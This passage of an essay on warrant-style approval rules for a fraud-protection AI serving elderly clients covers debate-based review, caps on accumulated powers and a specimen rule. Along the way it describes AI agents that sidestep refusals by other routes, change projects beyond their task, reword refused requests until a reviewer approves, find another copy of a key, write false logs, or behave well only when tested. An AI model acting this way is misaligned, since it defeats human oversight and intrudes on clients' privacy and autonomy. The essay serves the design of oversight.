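The results were mixed when a weaker AI model was the judge. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Other research is more favorable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single advocate for all five types of judge it tested, both human and AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in fields where answers can be checked.

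A judge can check only some parts of a request about fraud. Anyone with the right records can find out whether the unknown telephone number belongs to the grandson, but no record can settle whether the risk justifies reading the client's messages. A software reviewer may be good enough for the factual question if an opponent argues against the request, while a person decides whether reading the messages is justified. The opponent must have access to the AI's records, because otherwise it can argue only from the facts the AI chose to present.

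### Protection by other means

A rule that requires permission restrains only the acts it lists. Suppose the list covers reading messages, freezing accounts and calling the police, and a reviewer refuses to let the AI read the client's messages. The AI could still ask the client's daughter to look through her mother's phone, search the grandson's public posts for signs of a new roof, or delay every payment on the pretext of verification. It could also try to talk the client out of sending money, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest it might succeed.

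Officials also find ways around the list. *From Data to Decisions* describes the "data broker loophole", in which government bodies avoid the Fourth Amendment's protections by acquiring personal data from commercial brokers. An AI agent may do something similar without intending to evade anyone, because its developers built it to find another way to finish a task.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents that ask permission to act, and surveyed another 115. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which was within its permissions but outside its task.

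Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Someone might tell an agent not to open a password file, or not to attempt anything that requires the password. A rule for protective AI could likewise define the act by its result, such as learning what is in a client's private conversations by any means, including through another person. After a refusal, the AI could not then seek the same information in any other way until it had new facts.

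A drawback of this broader wording is that the AI could no longer ask the daughter whether her mother had mentioned a roof, as a considerate neighbor might. People would also argue about borderline cases, such as a relative who volunteers the information. Warnings to the client herself should probably stay off the list, because an AI that needs approval to speak to her would be of little use. But the AI should record them, so that an auditor can see whether a warning has turned into weeks of pressure.

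The list should also cover reading by machine. A company could argue that nobody has read the client's messages if only software has processed them, but that is a weak excuse when the software can freeze her account because of what it finds. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a related idea, "human observability", as the first test of whether automated steps in processing communications are valid. According to the article, American intelligence agencies have recently adopted automated tools for processing the communications they collect, and the published descriptions are heavily censored.

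### What a hundred approvals add up to

Even careful reviewers could approve 100 well-supported requests about the client over two years. Together, those approvals could give the AI control over her money, her contacts and her movements. The first might let it hold large payments to one new payee. Later ones might let it hold payments to any new payee, read her messages with several people, block certain callers, tell her daughter about cash withdrawals and lock her front door at night. A relative who wanted that much control would normally have to ask a court for guardianship, but no reviewer would have considered whether the client needed a guardian.

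The threshold formula doesn't account for this problem because it weighs each act separately. In the earlier example, reading the client's messages with one person had a net gain of 5. Suppose the AI has equally good grounds to read her messages with 20 people, but each pair of conversations reveals something that neither would reveal alone, which adds a harm of 1. A reviewer who considers the requests one at a time approves all 20 and expects a total gain of 100. But 20 conversations make 190 pairs, so the result is a net loss of 90. The total gain peaks at 15, with five or six conversations, and falls to zero at 11.

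*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) makes the general argument for judging sequences of actions, although its concern is global catastrophe. Developers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, but a long series of permitted actions can still change the situation until the next permitted action becomes dangerous. Osogami therefore proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take without supervision. Regulators would raise the limit by one action only after seeing good evidence that all shorter sequences are very safe.

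The argument applies to the client, but the limit would not protect her. Under Osogami's proposal, an agent that reaches its limit can consult a human and continue under supervision. A reviewer approved all 100 of the AI's acts, so the AI would never have reached the limit. A cap for protective AI must count the powers in force, including approved ones. It must also count them across systems, as Osogami suggests for groups of agents. Otherwise, the company could divide the same control among a payments agent, a health agent and a home-security agent.

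Simply counting powers is still crude, because a hundred reminders to take medicine restrict the client's freedom less than a frozen account and a locked door. Reviewers therefore need to see the full list of current powers with every new request and decide whether the client could still run her own life if they granted another.

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Tokson (2025) draws on scholarship that treats the Fourth Amendment as a check on concentrated power as well as a protection for privacy. Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Tokson fears that automated systems would obey government orders that people might refuse. When South Korea's president sent troops to take over parliament in 2024, for example, the soldiers did not fire on the unarmed people who resisted.

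Requiring evidence restrains an officer partly because the officer cannot watch everyone all the time. Tokson also points out that pervasive surveillance could produce probable cause against almost everyone, at least for offenses such as speeding. The authorities could then choose whom to pursue. Suppose an AI runs 50 independent checks on the client each month, each with a 2 percent chance of meeting the standard of proof when nothing is wrong. The chance that at least one check meets it is 64 percent in the first month and almost 100 percent within a year. Even if a reviewer decided every request correctly, the company could still gain access to nearly any client it chose.

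Tokson's remedies for police cameras, which do not always include an individual warrant, include limiting AI surveillance to certain serious crimes, forbidding AI systems to generate their own crime reports, and letting civilian boards approve or reject whole programs. A private company does not command the police, but power over 100,000 people's accounts is still a lot for one organization. Forbidding a fraud monitor to report what it detects would defeat its purpose. The other two limits would suit a company better, since a public board could decide which harms are serious enough to look for and how much total authority the company may hold.

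### Why an AI may be easier to bind than an officer

A police officer can physically enter a house without a warrant, but developers can build an AI that is unable to open the client's messages until a reviewer releases the key. The Singapore Consensus reports that the major platforms for AI agents already let an agent pause before an important action and resume only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version also lets the person change the details of the action first.

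An AI's records can also be more complete than a court's. The Utah researchers could get the text of approved applications only, because state agencies keep refused and withdrawn ones for at most about six months, so they could not compare what judges refused with what they approved. A review service for AI could keep every draft, every refusal and every search that found nothing. But a complete record is useful only if someone reads it. Salerno and colleagues found that 58 percent of practitioners wanted permanent logs, but 42 percent sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the reasoning that agents already display.

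Complete records let the company replay a request. It could remove the client's name from her case and send the case to 50 reviewers, then to 50 others with one fact changed, such as who owns the telephone number. If both groups approve it equally often, the reviewers are probably ignoring that fact. Replays would complement planted requests because they test reviewers on the mistakes that real applications contain. The company could also rerun the AI with a roofer's invoice added to its records to see whether it still asks to read the messages.

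Finally, delay and inconvenience deter many police officers from seeking warrants, but an AI can prepare its ten-thousandth application as carefully as its first. It could also keep rewording a refused request and resubmitting it. If it sends 20 versions of a bad request to different reviewers, each of whom wrongly approves one bad request in ten, the chance that at least one approves is 88 percent. The AI should therefore have to disclose earlier refusals, as wiretap applicants do, and return to the reviewer who refused.

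All of these advantages depend on the AI complying. A warrant rule determines which requests to grant, but it does not ensure that the AI waits for the answer. A capable system might find another copy of the key, write a false log, or behave well only when it recognizes a test. Osogami warns of this last possibility and leaves open how to make agents stop reliably at a limit. To make the AI wait, its developers need to train it to accept limits and use separate systems to hold the keys and keep the logs.

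### A specimen rule

The rule below is for the company with 100,000 clients. Its terms for reviewers draw partly on *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which recommends that the people who oversee AI agents gain nothing from approving the agents' output, have no targets that discourage scrutiny, and rotate between tasks. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Element | What the rule requires | What it costs |
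|---|---|---|
| Listed acts | The AI needs approval to learn what is in private messages, restrict a client's money, contacts or movements, or report a client to anyone, whatever method it uses. In a few listed emergencies it may act first and must report within a day. | Harmless questions to relatives may have to wait, and people will dispute borderline cases. |
| Standard of proof | Facts about this client must put the chance of harm above 0.05 for a one-day hold on a payment, 0.2 for reading messages and 0.5 for calling the police. Milder acts must have failed or be likely to fail. | Some victims will lose money before the evidence is strong enough. |
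| Reviewer | An independent body decides, with 12 minutes for each request that software forwards to a person. Reviewers rotate and have no approval targets. | The body needs 25 reviewers on duty for 1,000 requests a day, and clients in danger may have to wait. |
| Opponent | A model from another developer argues against each forwarded request, using the same records. | Another system sees the client's private data, and the reviewer has more to read. |
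| Expiry date | Permission to read messages ends after 48 hours, a hold on a payment after three days, and any other restriction after 30 days. | Renewals add up to 100 requests a day, and protection may lapse while a danger continues. |
| Cap on total authority | No client may be under more than three restrictions that last longer than three days, and no more than 1 percent of clients may be under any. Only a court can allow more. | The cap may block a justified restriction, especially during a wave of fraud. |
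| Notice | The client learns of every request about her within 30 days, including refused ones, unless a reviewer postpones the notice. | Notices may upset clients or alert a swindler who reads their messages. |
| Later audit | Outsiders reinvestigate ten approved acts a day and test the reviewers with planted requests. | The audit needs two or three investigators, who intrude on the clients again. |

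The staff costs are manageable. The 25 reviewers, the two people who check the software's approvals, the auditors and the time for renewals come to about 33 people on duty each day. At $60 an hour, they would cost about $58 per client a year, compared with $438 for a careful human review of every request. The software and the court's time would add to this.

The cap would take almost no resources to run, but it would probably be the hardest element to keep. If a client under three restrictions lost her savings, her family could point to a fourth request, backed by strong evidence, that the cap had blocked. Other clients would have kept some control over their own lives because of the cap, but that benefit would be much harder to see.
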